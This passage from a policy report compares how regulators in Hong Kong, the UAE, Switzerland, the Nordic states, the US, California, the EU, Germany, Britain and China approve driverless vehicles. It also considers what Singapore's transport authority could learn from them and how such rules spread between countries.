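In Hong Kong China News Agency's *“車內無司機”* (2026), the head of a smart transport alliance pointed out that the leading AV companies all come from markets with left-hand-drive cars, so their systems had to adapt to Hong Kong. He thought about a year and a half of trials had probably been enough for them to do so. Autonomous vehicles in Hong Kong had driven more than 240,000 km by then. The agency also considered the rules on liability and insurance unfinished.

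Singapore could easily adopt the Hong Kong Transport Department's practice of publishing the conditions attached to each licence, which lets residents look up what a vehicle may do on a particular road. The department's *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026), for example, allows one scheme to carry passengers around the clock on a non-commercial basis and specifies where the vehicles may go.

Hong Kong also defines a reportable event broadly, to include a collision with any object, any incident that endangers a person, and any defect that stops the vehicle for more than an hour. The near miss with the schoolgirl in Punggol would clearly have counted, regardless of who filmed it. The company must notify the department of these events within 24 hours, and every six months it must send the department its mileage, accident rate and takeovers. The reports help the public only if the department publishes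 them.

Hong Kong's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Vehicles) Regulation* (2023) gives a company that disagrees with a decision the right to a review by a transport tribunal. In Singapore, the minister makes the final decision when the Land Transport Authority cancels an authorisation.

### The transport authority as examiner

Dubai and Abu Dhabi are both part of the United Arab Emirates but have separate transport authorities. Each authority makes its own decision on whether to approve driverless vehicles, but neither relies only on its own tests.

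Dubai first regulated test runs in 2019 and then passed Law No. 9 of 2023 on operating AVs, according to the UAE Government's *Use of autonomous vehicles*. Its Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) sets safety benchmarks, routes and speed limits, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai*. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid issues law for operating autonomous vehicles in Dubai* reported in 2023 that a vehicle gets a licence only after passing the RTA's technical test, which covers, among other things, its ability to read road signs.

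The later executive regulations also require a good deal of outside evidence. Gulf News' *RTA sets safety, licensing and operational standards for self-driving vehicles* lists some of the seven criteria. The maker must certify that the vehicle has completed road trials in its home country or elsewhere, and the vehicle must conform to Emirati or Gulf standards. It must also pass operational tests in Dubai's climate, and the data must be shared with the RTA.

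This division is sensible because a record from Guangzhou or California is least likely to cover heat and dust. The maker's certificate is the weak part, since a company that wants a licence is certifying its own success. The RTA would have to ask for the underlying records to learn much from the certificate.

The law firm Bracewell notes in *Driverless in Dubai* that the law gives the RTA wide discretion. Stephan Appt, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought Dubai would attract developers because it has "much less red tape" than Europe. The RTA also has to promote Dubai's strategy to make a quarter of its transport autonomous by 2030, so, like the LTA, it has a reason to want the vehicles it examines to pass.

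Dubai's light rules did not prevent delays caused by its supplier. In 2023, it expected ten taxis from the American company Cruise to begin carrying passengers late that year. That October, one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the company halted its driverless service. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A crash abroad can delay a small jurisdiction's plans by years, even if its law and roads are ready.

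On 13 November 2025, Abu Dhabi's Integrated Transport Centre announced the start of commercial service with fully driverless vehicles (Abu Dhabi Mobility, *Abu Dhabi Becomes the First City in the Region*, 2025). The centre worked with the Regulations Lab, a federal office, under the supervision of a council for autonomous systems, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Under supervision of Smart and Autonomous Systems Council, Integrated Transport Centre*. A small authority can get legal expertise it lacks by sharing the work with a federal office.

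The first two permits went to WeRide, which works with Uber and a local fleet operator, and to AutoGo–K2, which works with Baidu. Gulf News' *What Abu Dhabi's commercial driverless car launch means for you* reports that both had passed months of supervised testing. Uber says WeRide's public rides without a specialist on board began on 26 November.

WeRide's history in Abu Dhabi makes the launch look less sudden. The company had operated robotaxis there since 2021 and had covered close to a million kilometres by October 2025, according to Just Auto's *WeRide to run robotaxis in Abu Dhabi*. That is about 25 times the distance in Hong Kong's Code for open roads. Because WeRide covered that distance locally, Abu Dhabi had less need to guess how well a foreign record would transfer. It isn't clear how much of the distance the permit required or what failure rate the authority was prepared to accept.

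### Foreign approval for the vehicle, local approval for the street

Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving, in force since 1 March 2025, relies on foreign regulators more openly than any other regime here. Under the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Verordnung über das automatisierte Fahren* (2024), Switzerland accepts a driverless model only if an authority in the European Union or the European Economic Area has issued its overall type approval. It allows no exemption from this requirement.

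A Swiss canton then decides where the vehicle may drive. An operator based in Switzerland applies to the canton where it will register the vehicle and describes the routes, any especially difficult spots, the radio coverage and the staffing. The canton must be satisfied that the vehicle can handle those roads by itself and that cyclists and pedestrians are properly considered. It may also refuse for local reasons, such as traffic planning or the quality of life in a residential area. If it approves the application, it publishes the approved area.

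This division lets the canton decide local matters, but the canton still relies on the manufacturer. The application must include an assessment of whether the proposed roads match the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and the manufacturer or its importer confirms that assessment. A canton that doubts the assessment can consult a federal advisory group or require one from an accredited organisation at the applicant's expense. Small cantons will probably need this help, because few of them can employ a specialist who understands, for example, how lidar performs in snow.

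The ordinance also reduces some of the benefit of being small, because a route that crosses into a second canton needs that canton's consent, and the municipalities along the way have a right to be heard. The federal roads office (ASTRA in German, FEDRO in English) issued directives (*Weisungen*) to help the cantons apply the criteria in December 2025, more than nine months after the ordinance took effect. The directives set out the procedure and how to assess safety, traffic flow and the needs of pedestrians and cyclists.

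Switzerland may suspend its recognition of a foreign approval if the vehicles directly endanger traffic, if the maker does too little after repeated incidents, or if odd manoeuvres keep obstructing other traffic. The last ground would cover an AV that keeps braking at green lights, even if it never hits anyone. ASTRA may demand access to the maker's software, relevant training data and test scenarios, though it would need skilled staff to make use of them. The LTA has no comparable explicit power over a foreign developer under its current rules. The remote operator must also work in Switzerland, so at least that person is within reach of the Swiss police and courts.

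Singapore's event recorder runs all the time, but this one runs only while the driving system is on. In a case like the January collision in Punggol, it would record the lane change just before the operator took over but might miss the impact.

Switzerland has so far made little use of this system. SATW's *Between a breakthrough and key security issues*, an article from a Swiss academy of engineering, explains that current projects run on pilot licences from ASTRA and that the ordinance is meant for later regular services. For now, Switzerland therefore belongs with the regimes that license each trial rather than those that rely on approvals made elsewhere.

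ASTRA's *Übersicht über abgeschlossene Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (2026) lists 16 finished pilots since 2015 and four that were running in June 2026. The permits for those four cover a delivery van in Bern, a bus in the old town of Arbon, four WeRide robotaxis in the Furttal and up to 25 Baidu robotaxis in eastern Switzerland. PostBus, which runs the Baidu pilot, completed its mapping runs and then started with five cars and safety drivers (PostBus' *AmiGo granted FEDRO permit and begins hands-free testing with safety drivers*).

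Each project removes the safety driver in stages. The Bern van is the furthest along: since May 2026, nobody has sat behind its wheel, but a supervisor in the passenger seat can still trigger an emergency stop. This intermediate stage is easy to arrange and useful, because the remote operator has to do the actual job while someone in the van can still prevent a serious accident. Björn Lindner, who runs the project for the logistics company Planzer, told SATW that network coverage was not yet good enough everywhere for remote monitoring.

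Under the two robotaxi permits, the number of staff per vehicle is also due to fall. Each car starts with its own remote operator, then two operators share four cars, and the ratio may fall further once the organisers have shown that the technology is ready. If a car gets stuck, a remote driver may steer it out of the way at no more than 5 km/h. The cars in eastern Switzerland do this in steps of 50 cm. This is a compromise between remote assistance, which may not free a blocked car, and remote driving at normal speed.

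Under ASTRA's June plan, the cars in the Furttal were to carry passengers only once they ran without a safety driver. In October, the service opened to the public with the driver still at the wheel, according to Le News' *Switzerland's first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). Three cars served about 100 stops in four municipalities, from 1pm to 5pm. The full plan is for four cars, about 460 stops and nine municipalities. Keeping the driver at first seems wise, since passengers do unexpected things and it helps to have someone in the car while the company learns what to expect.

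Switzerland is less open about incidents than Singapore has recently become. On 30 November 2026, ASTRA released an overview of events in its pilots after a freedom of information request. It includes a February collision in which someone drove into the back of a Furttal test car standing in a queue, according to The Machine Record's *An automated-driving test vehicle standing in a queue in the Furttal*. The overview doesn't show whether the car was in automated mode.

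### Permits on the applicant's own evidence

Norway, Finland and Estonia initially asked applicants to justify their own tests. Norway's act on testing self-driving vehicles took effect in January 2018, and the roads administration grants permits based on the applicant's plan and risk assessment. Finland allowed tests without a separate trial law. Its transport agency issues test plates to companies that submit a test plan, and Finnish law does not require the driver to sit inside the vehicle. Estonia began allowing tests on public roads in 2017, provided that a person could take control of the vehicle.

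These permits need few staff and little time, but the official who reviews the safety case has no independent results to check it against. This matters more for an empty robotaxi at 80 km/h than for a slow shuttle with an attendant.

Denmark's trial scheme of July 2017 was stricter. An independent assessor had to examine each project, and the government then issued a separate order for each trial. The first shuttles under the scheme began carrying passengers in Aalborg only in 2020. The Danish company that ran them, now called Holo, had already started a service in Oslo in 2019. Norway's market is no bigger than Denmark's, so the rules seem to explain much of the Danish delay. The assessor may not have been the main obstacle, since issuing a separate order for every trial is slow, as Singapore found before 2017.

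In April 2025, Luxembourg gave Pony.ai, the company behind ComfortDelGro's shuttles in Punggol, a permit to test robotaxis on its roads. Luxembourg is an odd case because foreign car makers often use its type-approval authority, and the country could have waited for approved driverless models.

New Zealand has no AV statute. Its law does not expressly require a driver on board, but a vehicle must meet the ordinary standards or obtain an exemption, and general road and workplace safety duties apply. The country has had few trials, mostly of slow shuttles. The law was hardly an obstacle, so the likelier reasons are the country's distance from AV developers, its small cities and the lack of anyone whose job was to recruit those developers.

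These are the schemes as they began, and later amendments may have changed the details. The schemes suggest that permissive rules aren't enough to attract companies, and that a slow procedure can keep away even those that want to come.

### Five regimes compared

Switzerland has two rows in the table because its pilots and its ordinance work so differently.

| Regime | Legal instrument | Main evidence | Vehicles or permits | Anyone running without a person on board? | A difficulty |
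|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Regulation and Code of Practice, in force March 2024 | Track report endorsed by a third party, then set distances on the route | 9 licences, 69 vehicles | Yes, in tests on Airport Island since July 2026 | Adapting systems from left-hand-drive markets |
| Abu Dhabi | Permits from the Integrated Transport Centre | Supervised local testing | 2 first commercial permits | Yes, in public service since November 2025 | Unclear what standard the permits required |
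| Dubai | Law No. 9 of 2023 and executive regulations | Maker's certificate of trials elsewhere, plus local tests | No confirmed total | Unconfirmed | First planned supplier left the business |
| Switzerland, pilots | Pilot licences from ASTRA | Proof of readiness at each phase | 4 permits in June 2026, up to about 31 vehicles | Not in Bern or the Furttal at last report | Patchy network coverage |
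| Switzerland, regular service | Ordinance, in force March 2025 | European type approval, plus the canton's approval of the area | None known | No | Needs a vehicle with European approval |

### Staff, delay and dependence

A regulator that tests vehicles itself has to pay for examiners and perhaps a track, whether or not anyone applies. With 69 vehicles from a handful of companies, Hong Kong would struggle to keep a full test centre busy. If the regulator uses outside testers instead, each company pays for testing when it applies. The regulator still needs a few people who can judge the test reports, and they are the hardest staff to find.

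Swiss experience suggests that accepting foreign approvals, which looks like the cheapest option, saves money later than expected. Switzerland's ordinance can't admit a vehicle that Europe has not approved, and the limited supply of approved vehicles has been the constraint. Baidu's cars in eastern Switzerland, for instance, have individual approvals for the pilot. PostBus wants them in regular service from 2027, according to SATW, but on a plain reading of the ordinance they would first need European approval. PostBus's timetable therefore depends on a foreign authority and on whether Baidu thinks the European market is worth the effort.

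That also explains why a modern law has been used so little. Uber announced robotaxis for Zurich without submitting an application, according to EBP's *Führerlose Autos* (2026), slides from a Swiss consultancy. The city wants AVs to complement public transport rather than compete with it, which may put some companies off. But the pilots show that companies will come to Switzerland when ASTRA can admit their vehicles by another route. The shortage of approved vehicles is probably a bigger obstacle than the cantons.

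In Hong Kong, the market seems to matter more than the rules. Six organisations obtained licences in less than two years, so the procedure is manageable, yet one developer has nearly three-quarters of the vehicles. Part of the reason may be that a pilot licence doesn't permit commercial operation, which requires further approvals. The Transport Department may also consider the effect on existing transport services. These conditions are easier for a bus company to accept than for a robotaxi start-up.

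All of the newer regimes include a local assessment. Hong Kong counts kilometres driven on the designated route, Dubai tests vehicles in its own climate, and the Swiss cantons approve the roads. Singapore likewise assesses vehicles on the actual route. This seems right, because local streets are the one subject a small regulator can know better than the developer. As with technical standards, it loses less by relying on work done elsewhere on sensors, brakes and cybersecurity.

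It is unclear whether approving vehicles locally gets the operator out of the vehicle sooner. Abu Dhabi approved its own vehicles and was first, but it also had four years of local driving, a government determined to be early and two developers willing to invest. Hong Kong is still testing its driverless cars on its airport island. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of the rules from that of the roads or the investment.

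Small regulators could learn more from their few cases by sharing records. Abu Dhabi now has data on how WeRide's system performs with nobody on board, which neither Singapore nor Switzerland can yet produce. Hong Kong will have similar data on Baidu's system, from roads where people drive on the left, as they do in Singapore. If the software is similar enough, the LTA or ASTRA would learn more about removing the operator from a few months of those records than from another year of supervised driving at home. The developers also hold the data, but a regulator that has already investigated the awkward cases is a better source.

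## How large jurisdictions approve driverless vehicles

The companies that supply small states with driving software have mostly built their track records under the regulators of a few large markets. How far a small state can rely on these records depends on what those regulators required. In much of the United States, a company may put a driverless car on the road without an official test of how it drives, whereas in the European Union it must first persuade an authority to approve the car.

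### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards, and makers certify that their own vehicles meet them. None of these standards yet measures how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. A company that adds sensors and software to an ordinary car can therefore meet them all without showing NHTSA that the car stops for pedestrians. If NHTSA later suspects a safety defect and the company refuses a recall, NHTSA has to prove the defect.

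NHTSA learns of problems largely through crash reports, which it has required from AV companies since 2021. Companies filed 927 reports in the year before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

One early investigation concerned Pony.ai, whose software now drives ComfortDelGro's shuttles in Punggol. In October 2021, one of its test cars in California hit a centre divider and a traffic sign less than 2.5 seconds after the driving system shut down. A diagnostic check had apparently flagged a tiny rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's position. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled three vehicles. A Punggol shuttle also hit a divider in January 2026, seemingly for a different reason. But the American recall report traces the California fault to a particular software function,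 while the LTA's review of the Punggol crash did not identify the object the shuttle had detected.

A car without a steering wheel can't meet some existing standards, so its maker needs an exemption. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The exemption lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 such vehicles over two years (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). Applicants have to make a case for their vehicle's safety, so federal officials currently examine a robotaxi without a steering wheel more closely than one with an unused steering wheel.

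That review may not last. The transport department has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's head told reporters that the agency would "absolutely" consider doing the same for steering wheels (Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026)). NHTSA says it is also writing performance requirements for AVs. If the exemptions end before those requirements exist, no federal agency will review a robotaxi before it goes into service.

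Congress has been considering a general AV law, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require a safety case from each manufacturer and override state AV laws. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a separate transport bill, with a federal framework for driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles, cleared a House committee in May. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

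### California's permits

California requires prior approval, which the federal system does not. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The two agencies have overlapping jurisdiction, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). San Francisco has no veto. It asked the commission to require safety standards before letting AVs expand in the city, but the commission allowed the expansion anyway.

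In April 2026, California's DMV adopted rules that require companies to obtain its permits in order. The developer of an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) of testing at each of two stages and prepare a safety case, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The developer of a heavy truck must complete 500,000 miles. Across both stages, the distance for a car is almost four times the total in Hong Kong's Code.

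The threshold mainly affects newcomers. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. That is about 61,000 miles a day, enough to finish a stage in less than a day. Singapore's whole fleet would need about two and a half months at its latest pace. California has no equivalent of CETRAN, so almost all the evidence comes from the company.

For years, companies testing in California had to report every disengagement, meaning each time the driving system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. The DMV's new rules replace this measure, which Singapore still relies on, with reports of system failures, hard braking and "immobilisations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away. These measures depend more on what the vehicle does and less on how cautious the operator is. The LTA would do well to collect them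 too, alongside the distance driven without intervention.

A small state should not copy California's definition of hard braking. California counts braking as hard only if the car slows by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for half a second or longer, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or higher. Most streets in a district like Punggol, in Singapore, have lower limits, so a shuttle that braked sharply at a green light on one of those streets would not be counted. The rule also applies only to vehicles on a testing permit.

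Until now, the DMV has learned of immobilised vehicles from social media and the news. The worst case came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and waited on hold for 53 minutes during one call. AV companies must now answer such calls within 30 seconds. A remote operations assessment that tests one stranded vehicle at a time would not show whether a company can cope when a power cut stops much of its fleet at once.

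Police officers may also issue a notice when an AV breaks a traffic rule, and the company has 72 hours to respond. These notices began on 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). They carry no set penalty, so their effect will depend on whether the DMV acts on repeated notices.

### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023, days after the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise run its robotaxis around the clock, the cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. It negotiated instead, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

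On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian on a San Francisco crossing, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7 mph, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023). Pulling over is often safer than stopping in the lane as a way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here staying put would have been much better. A test of how an AV stops should therefore include a collision, with a dummy left under or beside the vehicle.

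Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. The video officials saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not tell them the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

The DMV gave two reasons for the order. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and the company's omission had made it harder for the DMV to evaluate them. The DMV treated the omission as a safety risk in itself, which seems right, because a regulator that relies on a company's evidence has little basis for judging safety if the company is selective about what it shares.

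The crash involved a car operating under the deployment permit, but the DMV also suspended the driverless testing permit because the test cars might behave the same way. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The suspension had no end date. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in effect in the meantime. To get the driverless permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and it never regained them. NHTSA separately fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.

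The case shows the risk of relying on a company's presentation of its own crash. The LTA would be wise to use its power to demand unedited recordings after every collision, before it hears the company's account. California was also lucky that a second agency had seen the rest of the video, and Singapore has fewer agencies that might notice missing footage.

Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can respond less drastically by reducing a fleet, shrinking its operating area or hours, or requiring a person on board. The LTA has had similar flexibility since 2017 because it sets the conditions of each authorisation. In November 2026, the LTA ordered Grab to stop testing at certain junctions, the kind of measure that the DMV could only negotiate in 2023.

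### European approval and German roads

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a manufacturer to show that its automated driving system will not increase risk compared with human-driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario.

A national approval authority, or a technical service that tests on its behalf, reviews the manufacturer's documents and then chooses functions to test on a track and the road. It also mimics faults by sending false signals to the vehicle's parts. The manufacturer may use simulation as evidence, but not as a substitute for the prescribed physical tests. The tests must also confirm "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour", for example near pedestrians and cyclists. Grab's vehicle apparently fell short of this in November, when it did not slow down until the girl stepped off the kerb.

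The manufacturer can keep its most sensitive safety analysis on its own premises, but the authority may inspect it there. The manufacturer's safety management system also needs a certificate, which is valid for at most three years. The authority must withdraw the certificate if it finds major problems that the manufacturer does not fix immediately, and the vehicle may also lose its approval.

The regulation covers only vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between hubs, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The EU also limits each driverless model to 1,500 registrations a year. In March 2026, the European Commission began lifting this cap, but only for valet parking, where cars may drive no faster than 30 km/h. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't help a robotaxi company that wants to sell thousands of vehicles.

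Each member state still regulates its own traffic and local transport services, so an approved vehicle does not automatically get access to the roads. Germany has had its own law for Level 4 vehicles since July 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority issues an operating permit for the vehicle, and the responsible authority in each federal state approves the area where it may drive. The law also requires a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The owner must have the vehicle thoroughly checked every 90 days. Either authority can revoke its own approval, so a problem at one junction need not end the vehicle's permit throughout Germany.

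This resembles the Swiss arrangement, but Germany has engineers who can examine the vehicle itself. In 2022, Germany gave one of its first Level 4 approvals to a valet parking system from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch at Stuttgart airport. Both companies are based in Stuttgart, so the German authority could inspect their work without leaving the country.

### Britain's responsible companies

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how an AV drives. Before a vehicle can count as self-driving, the government must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act calls this legal standard the "self-driving test" and leaves later regulations to determine what evidence will meet it. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

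Each authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer. If nobody on board is responsible for driving, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government can fine the entity or the operator, order it to correct a problem, or suspend or withdraw its approval. It is a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under such a law, prosecutors might have pursued Cruise's managers over the missing part of the video.

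Singapore's proposed licence for the technology company is close to this model. The British entity must also have enough money to meet its obligations, which addresses the Singapore lawyers' concern about underfunded subsidiaries.

The UK government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it decided to allow pilot passenger services without a safety driver from spring 2026, under a separate permit. The local licensing authority must consent to any taxi-like service, so Transport for London can refuse a robotaxi company, which San Francisco can't do.

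### China's city permits and national pilot

Guangzhou's developers built their records under a system that mostly works city by city. A company first tests its cars on a closed site, then applies to the city to test on public roads, carry passengers on trial and eventually charge fares. National guidelines from 2021 set a minimum of 240 hours or 1,000 km of driving in the area before passenger trials, with no traffic offences and no accidents for which the car was to blame. Almost any company would reach the distance first, since a car averaging about 4 km/h would cover 1,000 km in 240 hours.

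A Chinese city permit doesn't prove that a company has a long driving record, although cities may require more than the minimum and many companies have driven far more. The LTA needs to know the distances and incidents behind the permit and which stage the cars had reached. It should also ask about any suspension or cancellation, since cities can suspend or cancel a permit after a serious accident or violation.

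City permits in China do not approve a car for sale nationwide. In November 2023, four national ministries began a pilot program for approving Level 3 and Level 4 cars, in which a manufacturer and a fleet operator apply together with a city's support. The manufacturer must pass tests and a safety assessment before its model can drive in the pilot area, and the ministries can halt the pilot if problems appear. The first approvals, in December 2025, went to two cars for use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Both were Level 3, so a driver still had to be ready to take over.

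China is also preparing a mandatory national standard. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the draft was complete and awaiting approval by June 2026. The draft includes standardised test scenarios. If China publishes the results by model, a small state could compare the cars it is offered before testing any of them.

### The UN rules and when they apply

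The UN forum adopted two sets of rules in June 2026, but neither yet gives a driverless car the right to drive anywhere. The UN Regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, and a country can stay out by notifying the United Nations that it disagrees with the Regulation or does not intend to apply it when it takes effect. The global technical regulation applies in a country only once that country writes it into its own law. The United States told the drafting group that it would first publish the text for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

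Both sets of rules put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Besides the management audit, safety case, tests and in-service monitoring, the manufacturer must fit each vehicle with a data recorder and show that its simulator is credible. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without driver controls.

Sidley notes that the rules do not set a single performance threshold. This lets them cover both a motorway truck and a city shuttle, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, calls the rules the beginning of a framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warns against treating them as a "definitive validation" of the technology.

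The table compares the regimes that decide whether a vehicle may operate.

| Regime | Burden of proof | Tests before public service | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | On NHTSA, to prove a defect | None by the agency | Recall, or an end to an exemption |
| California | On the company at each permit | The company's own staged road testing | DMV restricts, suspends or revokes the permit |
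| European Union | On the manufacturer | Track, road and fault tests chosen by the authority | Authority withdraws the certificate or approval |
| Germany | On the manufacturer and the operator | Vehicle assessment, then approval of the area | Either authority revokes its approval |
| Britain, from 2027 | On the self-driving entity and the operator | Evidence that regulations will specify | Government suspends or withdraws the authorisation |
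| China | On the company, and on the manufacturer in the national pilot | Closed-site and road tests | City or ministries halt the trial |

### What size changes

The largest markets have the most influence while others are still writing the rules. China led the drafting of the core content of the global technical regulation and submitted dozens of proposals, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). China could support its proposals with its own test data, which a state with 30 AVs can't match. Companies testing in California drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, over 50 times what Singapore's fleet would cover in a year at its 2026 pace.

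A large market can also make companies change their vehicles. California now requires driverless cars to have a voice link between emergency crews and the company's remote staff, and a way for the crews to move a stuck car. Waymo carries more than a million passengers a month in the state, so it will install what the rules require. Pony.ai had only a small test fleet there and moved its operations elsewhere after trouble with its permits. A regulator's leverage seems to depend more on how much business a company would lose by leaving than on the jurisdiction's population.

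Large regulators do not always use this leverage. In the United States, federal regulators are changing the rules to fit Zoox's vehicle at least as much as Zoox is changing the vehicle to comply. A government that wants its companies to lead the world has a reason to be lenient with them. Singapore has less reason to protect a software developer in Guangzhou, although it wants the shuttles to run.

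A small state mostly has to choose among finished products, but it can insist on features that already exist. A company that has built a voice link for California can offer it elsewhere at little extra cost. A small state may also have more influence than the size of its market alone would give it, because companies like WeRide use each foreign approval to win the next one. A public suspension in Singapore could hurt WeRide in Zurich and Abu Dhabi.

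A small regulator's clearest advantage is that it can inspect every vehicle and route. An inspector who spent a working day on each vehicle could examine Singapore's 30 AVs in six weeks, but would need about ten years for the 2,500 that Zoox alone may deploy. The LTA could also have someone watch every turn on a shuttle's route at different hours and in the rain, which no Californian official can do for all of San Francisco.

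To learn why the software made a particular decision, the LTA needs the records that large regulators can demand from the developer, because an inspection won't show this. It could make each authorisation conditional on receiving copies of every crash report, recall notice and suspension order that the supplier has filed or received abroad. The supplier already has these documents, so refusing to share them would be a reason for doubt.

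## Whether small states' rules spread abroad

Hong Kong's Code of Practice and the airport guidance from Singapore's aviation authority, CAAS, both require about 41,000 km of test driving, the longest stage being 27,500 km. Two regulators are very unlikely to have chosen such unusual figures independently. Hong Kong's Code took effect in March 2024 and the CAAS guidance dates from 2025, so CAAS probably took the figures from Hong Kong, unless both regulators took them from an older source.

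Most similarities between AV rules are harder to interpret. Nearly every regulator began by requiring a safety operator, but early AVs needed one, so each regulator could have adopted that rule independently.

### Four mechanisms and a null hypothesis

Policy diffusion means that one jurisdiction's choice of a rule changes the chance that others adopt it. Gilardi (2016) distinguishes it from convergence, in which policies become more alike for whatever reason. In their introduction to a set of papers on the spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) take as their null hypothesis that governments decide independently. A shortage of bus drivers, for example, might lead several governments to allow AVs in the same year without influencing one another. To reject the null hypothesis, a researcher has to show that domestic conditions alone can't explain when a government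 acted.

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested four mechanisms by which policies spread between governments, using the antismoking laws of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. In learning, officials adopt a rule because it seems to have worked elsewhere. In competition, they respond to the economic effects of other governments' rules. In imitation, they copy a government they would like to resemble, regardless of the rule's effects. In coercion, a more powerful government or an international body pressures them to adopt a rule.

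| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it | Closest AV case |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Adoption becomes likelier after measurable success elsewhere | Early AV laws in US states |
| Competition | A government reacts to the rules of places that want the same companies | Arizona's welcome to Uber in 2016 |
| Imitation | A government copies a prominent one regardless of results | Laws passed to climb a readiness ranking |
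| Coercion | A powerful actor wants the rule, and governments that depend on it comply | No clear case yet |

Simmons and colleagues also describe a softer kind of coercion, in which the rules of powerful countries become the standard that everyone else is expected to adopt. The new UN regulation could work this way, because a small state that stays out of it will have trouble finding vehicles built to any other standard.

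Shipan and Volden found evidence for all four mechanisms. Smaller cities were worse at learning than larger ones, more exposed to competition, and more likely to imitate. The study looked at American smoking laws, which are very different from AV rules, but a small transport agency may well have the same trouble learning if nobody on its staff has time to study foreign results.

It is also hard to show that governments learn from each other's AV rules. Shipan and Volden could not measure each city's success, so they used the spread of a law within a state as a sign that other cities had the opportunity to learn from it. They thought this reasonable because health research had shown that such laws worked and cities rarely repealed them. But nobody has yet shown that a closed-circuit test or a 27,500 km stage prevents crashes. For now, regulators who study Hong Kong can mostly learn that companies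 will accept its rules.

### Where TR 68 has gone

The trade report *TÜV SÜD involved in Singapore autonomous vehicle standards development* suggested that TR 68 "could be used as a blueprint for future international standards". The TÜV SÜD expert it quotes made the smaller claim that the guidelines were a world first.

The clearest known case of adoption abroad is the 2022 ISO standard that applies all four parts of Singapore's TR 68 to the validation of AVs for transport services. This is a success for a provisional document from a city-state. It is weaker evidence that people abroad assessed TR 68 and approved of it, because Singapore took part in ISO's work and there were few test results to assess by then.

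Neighbouring Malaysia's national standard, MS 2730:2021, would be a better test of whether TR 68 has spread. It came out two years after the first edition of TR 68, but whether it borrows from TR 68 is unconfirmed. Matching definitions, or an arbitrary number that appears in both, would be much stronger evidence of borrowing than shared topics such as cybersecurity, which any AV standard needs to cover.

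Part 1 of TR 68, on driving behaviour, has the least foreign competition but may also be the hardest for other countries to adopt, because it is tied to Singapore's driving handbooks. A Malaysian or Thai regulator could borrow the method of turning a handbook into testable rules but would still have to redo most of the work. Part 4's data formats should be easier to adopt.

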